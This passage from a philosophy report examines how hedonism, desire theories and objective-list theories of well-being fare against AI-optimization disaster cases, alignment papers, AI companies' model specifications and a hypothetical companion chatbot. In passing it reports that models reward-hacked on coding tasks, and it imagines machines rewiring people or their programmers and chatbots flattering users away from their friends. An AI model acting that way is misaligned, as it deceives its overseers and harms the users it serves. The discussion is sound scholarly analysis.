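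Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, gave Gioino a similar warning about "hitting the wrong target". The helpful assistant that users talk to may be a role, and what seems good for the role need not be good for the system that plays it. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* gives an example of how this could mislead people who want to help. Suppose developers train a model to stop expressing frustration. Its answers become cheerful, but its written reasoning may remain as negative as before, which would repeat the mistake of the smiling faces on a small scale.

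Researchers can narrow the gap. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether several measures agree and whether a supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The euphorics partly pass these checks, since models given euphorics were also less likely to end a conversation. But Williams's doubts would remain even if all the measures agreed, because strong preferences could explain the agreement just as well as pleasure could.

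The distinction between preference and pleasure matters less to a desire theorist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* (which shares its title with Ren's paper) that some AI agents already have well-being and that having it does not depend on consciousness. If they are right, and if the models' choices express real desires, a picture of noise might be among the best things that could happen to a model on a summative desire theory. Anyone who finds this absurd is reacting much as Parfit hoped readers would to his drug example. But this reaction is weaker evidence against the theory than the reaction to Parfit's example, because it may come from doubting that the model has any well-being at all.

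## Tests for telling the diagnoses apart

A disaster case usually prompts several reactions at once. Someone who recoils from the electrode world may be reacting to the forced surgery, the end of human history or the lives people lead afterwards, and each reaction supports a different diagnosis. The four questions below try to separate these reactions by changing a single feature of the case and seeing whether the judgement changes too. They are this report's own synthesis, not an established procedure, although each borrows from existing philosophical arguments.

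1. The target test: suppose the machine's target had been exactly what the theory names. Would the outcome still be bad? If not, the target was at fault.
2. The chance test: suppose the same outcome had come about by chance, with no agent maximizing anything. Would it still be bad? If so, maximizing is not the whole story.
3. The ordinary-lives test: does the theory also misrank two ordinary lives? If so, it is in trouble without any extremes.
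4. The for-whom test: is the outcome bad for the people in it, or bad in some other way? Only badness for the people in it counts against a theory of well-being.

"Bad" here means worse than some alternative that the theory, together with welfarism, ranks lower. A galaxy of tiny pleased minds might be mildly good and still be a problem for a hedonist who has to rank it above any galaxy of ordinary lives.

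### Judging a thing as if it existed alone

The chance test is related to the method of isolation, which G. E. Moore used in *Principia Ethica* (1903) to find out what is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), the method is to consider whether a universe containing only the thing in question would be good. Nothing else can then affect the answer. Money would be worthless in a universe containing nothing else, so it is good only as a means.

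Moore used the method against hedonism. He asked whether a universe containing only the consciousness of pleasure, in any quantity, would be very good, and thought it clearly would not. He also imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it unreal. He judged this universe much worse than one where the scenery and companions existed. So Moore had considered cases similar to hedonium and the experience machine long before either had a name. But his verdicts are about how good a universe is, and he rejected the idea that something can be good *for* a person. To use his verdicts as objections to a theory of well-being, we also need the for-whom test.

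Moore also denied that the value of a whole always equals the sum of what its parts would be worth separately. If the parts are worth *a* and *b*, the whole is worth *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* comes from their combination. Suppose that hearing a symphony without pleasure is worth 0, pleasure by itself is worth 1, and enjoying the symphony is worth 10, so *c* is 9. Henry Sidgwick had argued that nothing would have value in a world without pleasure, and concluded that pleasure must be the only ultimate good. In this example, removing the pleasure removes all the value, but pleasure alone is worth only a tenth of the whole. Designers who followed Sidgwick's reasoning and told a machine to mass-produce pleasure would get a tenth of the value they expected. The example also shows that pleasure could be worth little by itself and still matter a great deal in an ordinary life.

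A drawback of isolation is that it removes a thing's relations to everything else. Moore accepted this because he thought that a thing's value in itself could depend only on properties it has whatever its surroundings. A. C. Ewing disagreed, and some things, such as a wilderness that people have never altered, do seem valuable for their own sake because of a relation. An outcome's history is also a relation, so if a blissful world is worse for having begun with the killing of humanity, we will miss this by imagining the world alone. The chance test therefore keeps the outcome's past and removes only the agent.

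*Our Stories* (Fischer 2009) discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a stroke or an accident leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies whatever desires remain. Fischer thinks the patient has been harmed, although the patient cannot experience the harm. No one in the example is maximizing anything. We don't pity real infants for being contented, so the harm seems to lie in what the adult lost. A universe that contained only the patient after the stroke would not include that loss.

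### Four cases, four tests

The table assumes that the theory under test is hedonism in every case except manufactured desires, where it is the summative desire theory.

| Case | Still bad with an exact target? | Still bad by chance? | Does the theory misrank ordinary lives? | Bad for whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | No, the outcome would not arise | Only for what it replaced | Not on the evidence of this case | Anyone it replaced |
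| Pleasure electrodes | Contested | Probably | Yes, if Kagan's deceived businessman fared worse | Contested |
| Manufactured desires | Yes | Probably | Yes, if Parfit's addict is no better off | Probably the people themselves |
| Pleasure-filled universe | Yes | Contested | The comparison doesn't reach the disputed claim | The humans it replaces, not the tiny minds |

The smiling faces are the clearest case of a mistaken target. If a natural process covered a lifeless planet with crystals shaped like smiles, the planet would be no worse than bare rock. Hedonism also gives the right result for ordinary lives, since it implies that a person who smiles through misery is worse off than one who is happy and never smiles. But blaming the target defends hedonism only against this disaster. A machine with the corrected target would produce pleasure, perhaps with electrodes or tiny minds, and we would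 have to ask the four questions about that outcome too.

The target test gives different results for the two versions of the electrode case. In one, the current causes craving without enjoyment, as Berridge suspects it did in the classic experiments, so a machine aiming at pleasure would use something else. In the other, the current is stipulated to cause enormous enjoyment, so correcting the target changes nothing, and most people still recoil.

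Nagel's case of the patient suggests that the electrode world would be bad even if it came about by chance. But a hedonist can agree that the patient was harmed, because someone reduced to the state of a contented infant probably feels less pleasure over the years than an adult with friends and work. To test hedonism, we have to imagine a stroke that leaves people far happier than they would otherwise have been. Many of us would still not wish that stroke on someone we love, though we may feel less sure.

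It is harder to say whom the electrodes are bad for. A suggestion by Stephen Darwall, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may help. He suggests that what contributes to a person's welfare is what one ought to want for that person's sake, insofar as one cares for them. We can imagine a wired man's sister who cares about him and sets aside what she wants for herself or for the world. If she ought to want him unplugged, the electrodes are bad for him. Hedonists will say that she ought to leave him connected, and that her wish to talk to him again is for her own sake. The suggestion makes the question more precise but doesn't settle it.

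When a machine manufactures desires, it raises exactly what well-being is on the summative theory, so a faulty target can't be to blame. A version of this case that happens by chance might be a fever that leaves its victims wanting only to lie still. Their relatives would surely call the fever a misfortune for them, even if someone then kept them comfortable.

Desire theorists can revise the theory, but ordinary lives cause trouble for several of the revisions. A theory that counts only present desires implies that an angry boy holding a gun to his head, who wants above all to spite his mother, does best to pull the trigger. A theory that gives priority to desires about one's whole life handles both this case and the addict's, but it has trouble with the orphan monk, who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. He could leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he prefers to stay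 because he has no idea what either life would be like. His life might still have gone better outside. Requiring full information handles the monk's case but not that of Rawls's man who counts blades of grass. Philosophers disagree about some of these cases, none of which involves a powerful machine.

The tests give their most mixed results on the pleasure-filled universe. Its target is stipulated to be exact. If countless tiny pleased minds arose naturally in an empty galaxy, few people would regret it, but many would think the galaxy less good than one with a few million full lives. Comparing two lives cannot settle this disagreement, which is about adding up well-being across beings. The outcome is plainly bad for any humans who die to make room, but not for the tiny minds. These results count mainly against adding up well-being across beings, and only weakly against hedonism as a theory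 of what is good for one being.

### Judgements about vast and alien outcomes

Some philosophers think that our reactions to such a universe are not evidence at all. *Intuitions about large number cases* (Pummer 2013) quotes John Broome, who writes that nobody has reason to trust intuitions about tens of billions of people, since "these numbers are beyond intuition". Broome compares us to bridge builders, who could judge a log by eye but needed theory once they began to work in steel and concrete.

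The comparison with engineering helps only partly. Engineers can load a bridge and see whether it holds, whereas a theory of value gets much of its support from judgements about familiar cases. Applying the theory to a universe of tiny minds extrapolates from those cases, and nobody can check the result.

In *In defence of repugnance* (2008), Huemer argues that several distorting influences may explain our resistance to the Repugnant Conclusion, and that theories designed to avoid it have even stranger implications. In *Revisionary intuitionism* (2008), he adds that abstract, formal judgements about value often survive sceptical challenges best. If so, a principle such as "more of a good thing is better" might deserve more trust than our horror at a universe of butterflies.

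Pummer defends the horrified reaction by starting with a smaller comparison. One person suffers two years of excruciating torture, and a great many others each have a mildly annoying hangnail for a minute. Many of us think that no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture. About 525,000 of these minutes make a year, so Pummer asks us to compare the torture with 4 years of hangnails, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. If we would change our minds at some enormous number, we should become less confident as the numbers grow. Pummer thinks many of us do not, and that this gives us a reason to believe we would say the same about numbers too large to imagine.

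This argument depends on how confidence would fall. Suppose we would change our minds at a trillion years. If confidence fell by the same amount each year, the loss between 4 years and 128 would be far too small to notice, since that is only about one part in eight billion of the way. But if it fell by the same amount with each doubling, the loss might be noticeable, since 128 years is five doublings out of about 38. We don't know which pattern our confidence would follow.

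One could also extrapolate the other way. Ten thousand hangnails may seem worse than one second of torture, 20,000 worse than two seconds, and so on up to two years. Pummer replies that many of us lose confidence in these comparisons once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers Broome's and Huemer's arguments and more empirical ones from Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton, and also finds the sceptics unconvincing.

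We can apply Pummer's method to the pleasure-filled universe by comparing one full human life with the brief delight of a hundred butterflies, then a thousand, then a stadium full. Someone who prefers the human life every time has some evidence against adding up well-being across individuals. But the method only addresses the worry that large numbers distort our intuitions, not the worry that we cannot imagine what a tiny artificial mind feels, if it feels anything.

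Moore's changing judgments are a reason for caution about alien cases. He asked readers to compare a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and concluded that the beautiful one was better. Later in the same book he said that beauty alone had little value and perhaps none, and in *Ethics* (1912) he held that every intrinsic good involves consciousness. He gave up his view within ten years, even though the case was simple and involved no large numbers. The surveys about Nozick's machine are another reason for caution, because answers shifted with small changes to the story.

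*When do intuitions need to be reliable?* objects to the whole debate by distinguishing intuitions that predict something from intuitions that express a normative attitude. Only predictions can be unreliable, so it makes little sense to dismiss someone's aversion to the Repugnant Conclusion because experience has never corrected it. But if my horror at the butterfly universe only expresses what I care about, it gives a hedonist who doesn't share it no evidence that hedonism or welfarism is false, though it may give me a reason not to build that universe.

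These doubts do little to weaken the other cases, because one person who is wired, or whom a fever has left wanting only to lie still, raises the same questions about well-being as eight billion such people.

### Goodness and the responses it calls for

The chance test assumes that a universe can be good or bad with nobody there to choose it or judge it. Judith Jarvis Thomson would reject this assumption, since she argued that nothing is simply good, only good in some way, such as good for someone or good as a toaster. Tucker (2017), in *Simply Good*, replies that when we ask whether the world is a good place, we don't mean good for some purpose or for ourselves. If Thomson is right, we can still ask whether the chance outcome is bad for anyone.

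Fitting-attitude accounts of value raise a different difficulty. They hold that something is good if it is fitting to favour it, for example by wanting it or taking pleasure in it. Scanlon's view that valuable things are those we have good reasons to respond to in certain ways is a related account. Krister Bykvist objects with the example of a world that contains happy egrets but never any beings with beliefs. That world seems good, yet nobody could sensibly take pleasure in believing that it is the actual world, because having that belief would make it false.

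Orsi, in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*, answers that we can, from our own world, take pleasure in contemplating the egrets without believing that they exist. We can similarly contemplate a disaster that arose by chance, and our response may be fitting even if nobody in the imagined universe could share it. So the chance test does not fail on these accounts. Hurtig (2019) presses a stronger version of the objection, asking defenders to explain how favouring that never happens can correspond to value that exists, but does not intend it to be decisive.

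Bykvist's second objection affects how we should carry out the test. It may be fitting to be more pleased by your own child's happiness than by another child's, or more upset by 100 real deaths yesterday than by 101 merely possible ones, even though the strength of these responses does not match how good or bad the events are. Orsi suggests that we respond as if it did not matter who we are or which world is actual. For the pleasure-filled universe, this means imagining that the machine replaces some other civilization instead of ours. If the horror fades, part of it was attachment to our own kind. That attachment may be reasonable, but it does not show that the outcome is worse.

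### The route or the end state

If an outcome stops seeming bad once we imagine that it came about by chance, the fault lies in how it was brought about, though not necessarily in the maximizing. The machine in the electrode case also operates on people without their consent, so we need a case with the coercion but not the maximizing. Suppose a surgeon implants electrodes in villagers at night, without their consent, because a tradition requires it, and has no interest in how much pleasure results. The surgeon acts wrongly without maximizing anything.

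We can compare this village with two others that end up in the same condition. In one, a fever has the same effect as the electrodes, and in the other, everyone asks for the electrodes after careful thought. Someone who objects only to the surgeon's village is objecting to the lack of consent, while someone who finds all three equally bad is objecting to the end state. I suspect many people would regret all three but think the surgeon's village is the worst, in which case both objections apply. Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction about equality, between people who think inequality is bad whatever its cause and people who object only when it results from wrongdoing.

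The distinction is harder to draw for manufactured desires, because some theories hold that well-being depends partly on how a person's desires formed. Suppose only freely formed desires count, and that a machine makes some people want only to lie still while a fever does the same to others. If only the manipulated people are badly off, two people who want, feel and get the same things can differ in well-being merely because an agent caused one person's desires. If both groups are badly off because neither chose the change, the climber who lost the use of her legs and came to love painting seems badly off too. Theorists who require freely formed desires need a way to distinguish the fever from the climber's accident, and they cannot appeal to manipulation, since nobody manipulated the fever patients or the climber.

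### Whether a theory can be shielded for ever

As Duhem pointed out about experiments, it is always logically possible to keep a theory by giving up some other assumption. A hedonist can likewise always say that the machine was not raising real pleasure. The target test makes this reply harder to abuse because the hedonist must say what real pleasure is, how we could recognize it, and what would happen if a machine raised exactly that. A hedonist who rejects each new description only because the result is horrible has changed the theory. "Real pleasure" now means pleasure in circumstances we approve of, so the new theory makes well-being depend partly on those circumstances.

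Revisions to a theory need a similar check. Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction helps with the case of the addict, but the smoker's miserable month gives him a separate reason for it. If the only support for a revision is that it removes a disaster, it only protects the theory. We can test for this by asking whether anyone would have adopted the revision if nobody had thought of the disaster.

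Defenders can also keep the target unchanged and explain away the judgement. Silverstein thinks we value truth for its own sake because it has usually led to happiness. An explanation like this could cover almost any judgement against hedonism, so a hedonist who uses it should say what it would not cover. One test would be a population in which the truth has reliably made people miserable for many generations, while false beliefs have served them well. On Silverstein's account, their attachment to truth should weaken. If it stayed as strong as ours, and no evolutionary advantage explained it, the hedonist would have to find another explanation or take the judgement seriously. Nobody can run this experiment, but describing it shows that the explanation rules something out.

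The ordinary-lives test leaves the least room for shielding because it involves no machine, and so no target to blame. A hedonist who agrees that Kagan's businessman fared worse than a man with the same experiences whose family really loved him must reject any hedonism on which only felt pleasure counts. Many hedonists will deny that he fared worse, which is a legitimate reply, but it commits them to a claim about his life that others can examine.

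Hedonists who are also welfarists should say whether they would accept the pleasure-filled universe if the machine had made no mistake. If they would, they can keep defending hedonism, welfarism and maximizing together, but they must deny what most people believe. If they would not, they have already rejected at least one of the three, and a better account of pleasure will not change that.

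## What the confusion does to the choice of a theory for AI

People who propose goals for AI systems often argue from disaster cases, so misdiagnosing one can lead them to discard a good theory or build on a bad one. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue from the case of an unstoppable genie, which announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it to.

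The genie is dangerous because it is very powerful and because it is literal, recognizing only precise statements of rules and values. Muehlhauser and Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that a machine far better than humans at achieving its goals would resemble the genie. They invite readers to apply the same test to any moral theory.

We can learn little about well-being from this test. A moral theory such as hedonistic utilitarianism combines a theory of well-being with welfarism and maximizing, so the genie tests all three together. The genie also follows any theory so literally that the result is likely to be horrifying whether or not the theory is true. Suppose you think a genie would produce a horrifying universe 95 per cent of the time if the theory you gave it were true, and 99 per cent if it were false. If you first gave the theory a 30 per cent chance of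 being true, a horrifying universe should lower that only to about 29 per cent.

### Pleasure and desire

Muehlhauser and Helm first imagine a machine that maximizes pleasure, and stress that its behaviour would depend on how its designers defined pleasure. One definition comes from neuroscience, where pleasure is a "gloss" that small regions of the brain add to sensations. A machine using this definition could add the maximum gloss to everything we feel, or rebuild our brains to add it to one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. On a broader definition, pleasure is whatever works as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer. The machine could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its reward signal as high as it could.

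They conclude that our dislike of worlds in which pleasure is "(more or less) maximized" suggests that pleasure is not the only thing we value. But pleasure may not be even roughly maximized in these worlds, because nothing in the story implies that minds running up a reward signal feel anything. If they don't, a hedonist will dislike that world as much as anyone, and the fault lies in the definition of pleasure. The altered brains are better evidence, since those people may feel intense pleasure. But the conclusion is still about what we value, and as Silverstein points out, we can value things that are not good for us.

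This confusion does little harm to Muehlhauser and Helm's main argument, which is that human values are complex and hard to specify. They could be hard to specify because pleasure is difficult to define or because we value many other things. The confusion matters much more to a reader who uses the passage to choose between hedonism and another theory.

Their example of a machine that minimizes human suffering is clearer. They expect it to kill everyone painlessly. A better definition of suffering would not prevent this, because dead people don't suffer on any definition. Either suffering is not all that matters, or minimizing it is the wrong response. Hedonists are not committed to this goal, because they also value the pleasure that dead people would miss.

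The passage on desire has a similar story but a different conclusion. Muehlhauser and Helm think that a machine told to maximize the satisfaction of human desires would probably rewire people to be satisfied lying quietly on the ground. One reason is that no world could satisfy everyone's current preferences, because each person's are inconsistent and different people's conflict. Both problems disappear if everyone wants only to lie on the ground.

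Muehlhauser and Helm specify that a desire is satisfied only if the desired thing really happens. On a summative desire theory, this machine therefore increases exactly what matters, which makes it a harder case for that theory than the reward signals were for hedonism. Yet Muehlhauser and Helm still recommend a family of desire theories, rather than concluding that we value something besides getting what we want. On these theories, what matters is what we would want if we knew more and had more of the desires we wish we had. Yudkowsky proposed a view of this kind in 2004, when he wrote that a powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition".

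So they reject hedonism partly because of a doubtful definition, but revise desire theory after a disaster that follows from the theory itself. They could defend this by saying desire theory is easier to repair, but they don't discuss repaired versions of hedonism such as Bramble's or Feldman's. They also admit that their own repair is unfinished, and ask how to extrapolate people's values, whose values to use, and whether the results would agree. A literal genie would also need a precise definition of "knew more", so replacing pleasure with ideal preferences does not solve the problem of literalness.

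### The dopamine drip

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus gave a similar example in the *New Yorker*. He warned that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put us all on "an intravenous dopamine drip" (quoted in Loosemore 2014, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*). He compared such solutions to those of a genie that gives us what we asked for instead of what we truly desire.

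However, the drip might not give us what we asked for. Berridge's work suggests that, like the electrodes, it might produce craving and very little pleasure. If it did produce enormous pleasure, the complaint would have to be that we wanted other things as well. Only this complaint is an objection to hedonism, and anyone who makes it still has to explain why getting those other things would be good for us.

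Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks the story is incoherent. It describes a system too clever for anyone to stop that still believes kindness might mean doing something to people violently against their will. If a person suggested this, we would question their sanity. Loosemore thinks such stories assume a machine that cannot doubt its own conclusions, and he counts the Golem Genie's literalness as an example. A real system would know that many of its concepts were vague, that its probabilities might be wrong, and that it had cut some of its searches short. If its programmers said the drip plan revealed a design error, it would have good reason to believe them. Loosemore expects that a system built to ignore such evidence would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

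The usual reply is that a machine can know what its makers meant without caring. Doubts about its own reasoning might lead it to check whether the drip is the best way to raise its target, but they wouldn't lead it to change the target unless its goals already included doing what its makers meant. Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, adds that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might find it easiest to rewire them. Loosemore objects that a machine instructed to check first would have to ask before rewiring anyone. That seems right if the instruction always takes priority, but someone would still have to build a machine in which it does.

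Experience with language models partly supports both sides. The models usually understand what users mean and act on it, much as Loosemore would expect. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models sometimes cheated on programming tasks while showing they knew the user didn't want this.

We learn little about well-being from either side's view of the machine. If Loosemore is right, the machine gives up the drip because its programmers never wanted it, and if his critics are right, it may raise a quantity that nobody wanted. Hedonism faces a harder case when the programmers are hedonists who meant exactly what they said. A machine that understood them perfectly and cared about doing what they meant would still give people as much pleasure as possible.

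### Rejecting a theory because a proxy failed

In work on AI, the word "preference" can mean either what people want or the evidence engineers have about what people want. When that evidence is misleading, the error can look like a failure of desire theory.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) largely avoids this mistake. It compares six things an AI might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests or well-being, and moral values. One objection to revealed preferences is that any behaviour is consistent with many different sets of goals. A machine watching someone light a cigarette cannot tell whether they love smoking or are failing to give it up. Desire theorists can accept this objection, since it concerns how to find out what the smoker wants.

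Gabriel also raises the problem of adaptive preferences, which is an objection to the theory itself. He then gives a separate objection to informed preferences, much like the one based on Rawls's example of a man who counts blades of grass. He does not treat the trouble with observing behaviour as a refutation of every view based on what people want.

User ratings are a poor guide to desires, so Anderson and colleagues' criticism of the ratings does not show that desires are a poor guide to well-being or that we should consult needs instead. One of their examples is a person who enjoys smoking but disdains the habit and worries about their health. A desire theorist can count all of that person's conflicting desires. Another example is a woman in labour who is in great pain and extremely happy. A hedonist can accept this too, if "pleasure" includes happiness of that kind. Anderson and colleagues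 conclude only that immediate satisfaction can be a misleading proxy.

### Treating a list of goods as a cure

After a simple measure fails, people naturally want a longer list. Gabriel sees much to recommend in aligning AI with people's objective interests, which on the most common accounts include health, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He says that such an AI would not help people harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others. This is plausible for an AI that served those interests, but an AI trained to raise measures of them could still harm people. For example, it might raise test scores by methods that make pupils miserable and teach them little.

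Gabriel warns elsewhere in the paper, when discussing literal instructions, that maximizing even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous. The warning applies equally to measures of well-being. He does not assume that a better list would make maximizing safe. He argues that using an innocent person as a scapegoat might prevent violence and serve a society's collective interest, and still be wrong.

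Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose that an AI should maximize *R* = α*Π* + β*F*, where *Π* is something like profit or engagement, *F* is flourishing, and α and β set the importance of each term. *F* is a weighted sum of six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary), with weights that add up to 1. As AI makes society richer, β approaches 1 and flourishing becomes the main goal.

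Suppose we score each dimension out of 10, weight them equally and start with 6 in each, so that *F* is 6. An AI then raises physical well-being to 9 and emotional and financial well-being to 10, leaves the spiritual and planetary scores unchanged, and drives relationships down to 1. *F* is now (9 + 10 + 10 + 1 + 6 + 6)/6 = 7. By this measure the AI has improved people's lives while leaving them with almost no relationships, even though relationships are on the list.

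Ruan and colleagues also discuss an existing benchmark that rates chatbots' answers for flourishing and combines the scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes very low scores. In the example, the geometric mean falls from 6 to about 5.6, but it would have risen to about 6.3 if the relationships score had fallen only to 2. This method therefore gives incomplete protection too.

Each item on the list also needs a measure. Ruan and colleagues suggest divorce rates as one indicator of how relationships are going. A system that took the goal of lowering the divorce rate literally could make divorces harder to get and keep people in miserable marriages.

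Ruan and colleagues are aware of these dangers. They warn, for instance, that more people may use support services either because they are worse off or because help has become easier to get. They also say that nobody should treat the total as a score for an AI to maximize on its own. Before approving a system, they would ordinarily require all of the following:

- the total improves compared with what would have happened otherwise;
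- no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold;
- no group of people suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result holds up under different weights, measures and time periods;
- no feasible alternative does better.

These rules could stop the AI in the example if someone set a high enough threshold for relationships. But they don't fit well with the formula, which contains no thresholds. An AI based on the rules would be much safer than one based on the formula alone, which would be a maximizer.

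Objective list theory may still be true. If friendship is good for people whether or not they miss it, the theory explains why the AI in the example has harmed them. But the failure of proxies for pleasure or desire is no reason to prefer the theory, since proxies for friendship can fail in the same way.

### Blaming every failure on implementation

A person can also protect a favourite theory by saying, whenever something goes wrong, that the machine was not really following it. The recent papers on AI and well-being give few clear examples of this, mainly because they do not defend a single theory. Loosemore's argument could be misused in this way. A hedonist might say that any machine that maximized pleasure and produced something horrible must have misunderstood pleasure. The target test is meant to limit such replies.

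Remaining neutral between theories creates a related difficulty. Anderson and colleagues want to follow users up days or weeks later, measuring such things as regret and progress towards their goals. They also suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people judge their lives as a whole. Suppose a chatbot reduced users' regret by persuading them to expect less from life. The researchers might say that the questionnaire had missed something, or that avoiding regret was less important than they had thought. In the first case they could improve the questionnaire, but in the second they would need to revise their view of what is good for people. If they had no such view, they would be tempted to keep improving the questionnaire.

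Ruan and colleagues face the same temptation on a larger scale. They suggest that rising anxiety and loss of meaning in rich countries show that those societies are pursuing the wrong objectives, such as economic growth. They may be right, since hardly anyone thinks well-being consists in GDP. But if a society pursued the six dimensions instead and its people were still badly off, the problem might be in the account of flourishing as well as in the indicators.

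### Putting limits in place of a view of what is good

Limiting optimization can make a mistake less serious, but it doesn't help us identify the mistake. Gabriel mentions "quantilizers", a design that can make an agent indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier. Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 plans by the pleasure they would produce and chooses at random from the best 100. If only the top plan involves electrodes, the chance of the agent using them falls from certainty to 1 in 100. But the agent still needs a ranking. If its designers had it rank the plans by the number of smiles instead, it would choose from the 100 with the most smiles, and many of those might be awful.

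Gabriel calls this kind of approach at most a partial solution to safety problems, and says that an AI could be safe and reliable but still far from what is best. He also argues that we don't need to identify the true moral theory before choosing principles for AI. Since people hold different reasonable beliefs, he thinks we should look for fair ways to choose principles that they can all endorse. This answers the question of who should decide. The people deciding would still have to consider whether those in the electrode world are badly off, and they couldn't work that out from the fairness of the procedure.

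In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) more directly criticize relying on limits. They describe most existing safety work as "negative alignment", which steers systems away from harmful behaviour but leaves a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". They want AI systems to support human flourishing as well. They write of "maximizing human flourishing" in the abstract, but later warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize, because they think people should direct their own lives. They would let users and communities decide what a system should pursue. Some people might want a system that simply follows instructions, while others might want one that encourages their long-term development.

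This protects people against developers who impose a single picture of the good life, but it protects them less against a system that influences what its users choose. If the chatbot in Carroll and colleagues' example converts Bob to conspiracy theories, he may sincerely ask for more of them.

Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that aiming at flourishing may lead models away from flattery, so that developers need not correct such faults one at a time. Whether it does depends on how developers recognize flourishing. If they rely mainly on users' contentment, flattery may look like a success, and the problem would return in how they measure flourishing.

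### What the AI companies have written

AI companies have to say how their models should treat people, even though philosophers disagree about well-being. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-purpose models but not all of its specialized ones. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic also cares more about whether Claude can act ethically in a given situation than about its ethical theorizing. Dataconomy's *Anthropic overhauls Claude's constitution with new safety ethics principles* (2026) adds that Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want from it.

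The word "flourishing" suggests something richer than momentary pleasure, but it does not commit Anthropic to a theory of well-being. A hedonist could understand it as lasting happiness, and a desire theorist as getting what one wants over a lifetime. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said that safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, should generally come first when aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A model can follow this priority even though its view of what is good may be wrong.

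In October 2026 OpenAI announced *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value. In practice this is closer to desire theory than Anthropic's emphasis on long-term flourishing is. But OpenAI can consistently tell a model to follow someone's wishes out of respect for their agency, even if fulfilling those wishes would not make the person better off.

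So neither company has based its models on a theory of well-being. That is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, and it works well when the theories agree, as they do about flattery. But words such as "harm" and "care" still have to mean something. Muehlhauser and Helm pointed out that if someone defined harm as pain in the nervous system, a rule against harming humans would cause much the same trouble as the goal of maximizing pleasure. A modern language model has a far better grasp of the ordinary meaning of "harm" than the Golem Genie does, but this helps least when people disagree about whether someone has been harmed at all.

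### A companion that makes people happier

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot and trains it to raise users' life satisfaction, measured by a monthly survey. After a year, the average score among 1,000 users has risen from 6.0 to 6.8 out of 10. But they now spend 4 hours a week with friends instead of 10, and their scores on a loneliness questionnaire have not changed.

The numbers are invented, but something like this could happen. Ruan and colleagues note that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while they spend less time with loved ones and have fewer people to call when they are ill. They also describe a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and others (2026), in which people given more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person and more likely to return to the chatbot.

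People who blame the target will doubt the survey. Users might give high scores because the chatbot keeps telling them how well they are doing, and their satisfaction might be fragile. Ruan and colleagues mention a woman whose chatbot companion lost its memories of her about once a week, and who grieved each time as if they had broken up. The company could ask users how they feel at random moments, follow them for longer, and compare them with people who do not use a chatbot. Ruan and colleagues think too few studies make this last comparison.

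The company should also ask whose satisfaction it has measured. Suppose each user had four friends who did not use the chatbot, and each friend lost 0.3 points of satisfaction because they saw less of the user. The friends lost 1,200 points in total, while the users gained 800. If the points were a fair measure of pleasure, a hedonist who is also a welfarist could object to the chatbot on these grounds without revising either view.

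Now suppose that the users really are happier and their friends are no worse off. People who blame the theory will say that the users have still lost something good for them, and will want the company to include friendship in the chatbot's goal. People who blame maximizing may agree that the extra happiness is good but object to a system that pursues it without limit, whatever happens to users' friendships. They might cap the time people can spend with the chatbot. They might also follow Anderson and colleagues' suggestion to let users choose whether it simply does what they ask, thinks problems through with them, or challenges them, while keeping the power to overrule it.

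The company may choose the wrong remedy.

| Remedy | If the survey was a poor measure | If happiness was not all that was good for users | If the fault was pursuing happiness without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure happiness better | Addresses the fault | Users may lose friends faster | The chatbot pursues the better measure just as hard |
| Add friendship to the goal | The poor measure remains, beside a new one | Addresses the fault, if the company can measure friendship | The chatbot may pester users to see people |
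| Cap use of the chatbot | Slows the harm | Slows the loss of friendship | Addresses the fault, at least in part |

Suppose the company improves its survey when the real problem is that happiness is not the only thing that is good for people. The chatbot will get better at making users happy and the company's figures will improve, but users may lose their friends sooner if being happy leads them to see no need for friends.

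If hedonism is true, adding friendship to the goal can make users worse off. A user whose only friends used to mock him might be much happier talking to the chatbot. A system that keeps sending him back to them makes him worse off for the sake of friendship, which according to hedonism is good only for the pleasure it brings. Even if friendship were good in itself, a system that measured it by hours spent with friends would make the same mistake, because his hours with these people would hardly be friendship.

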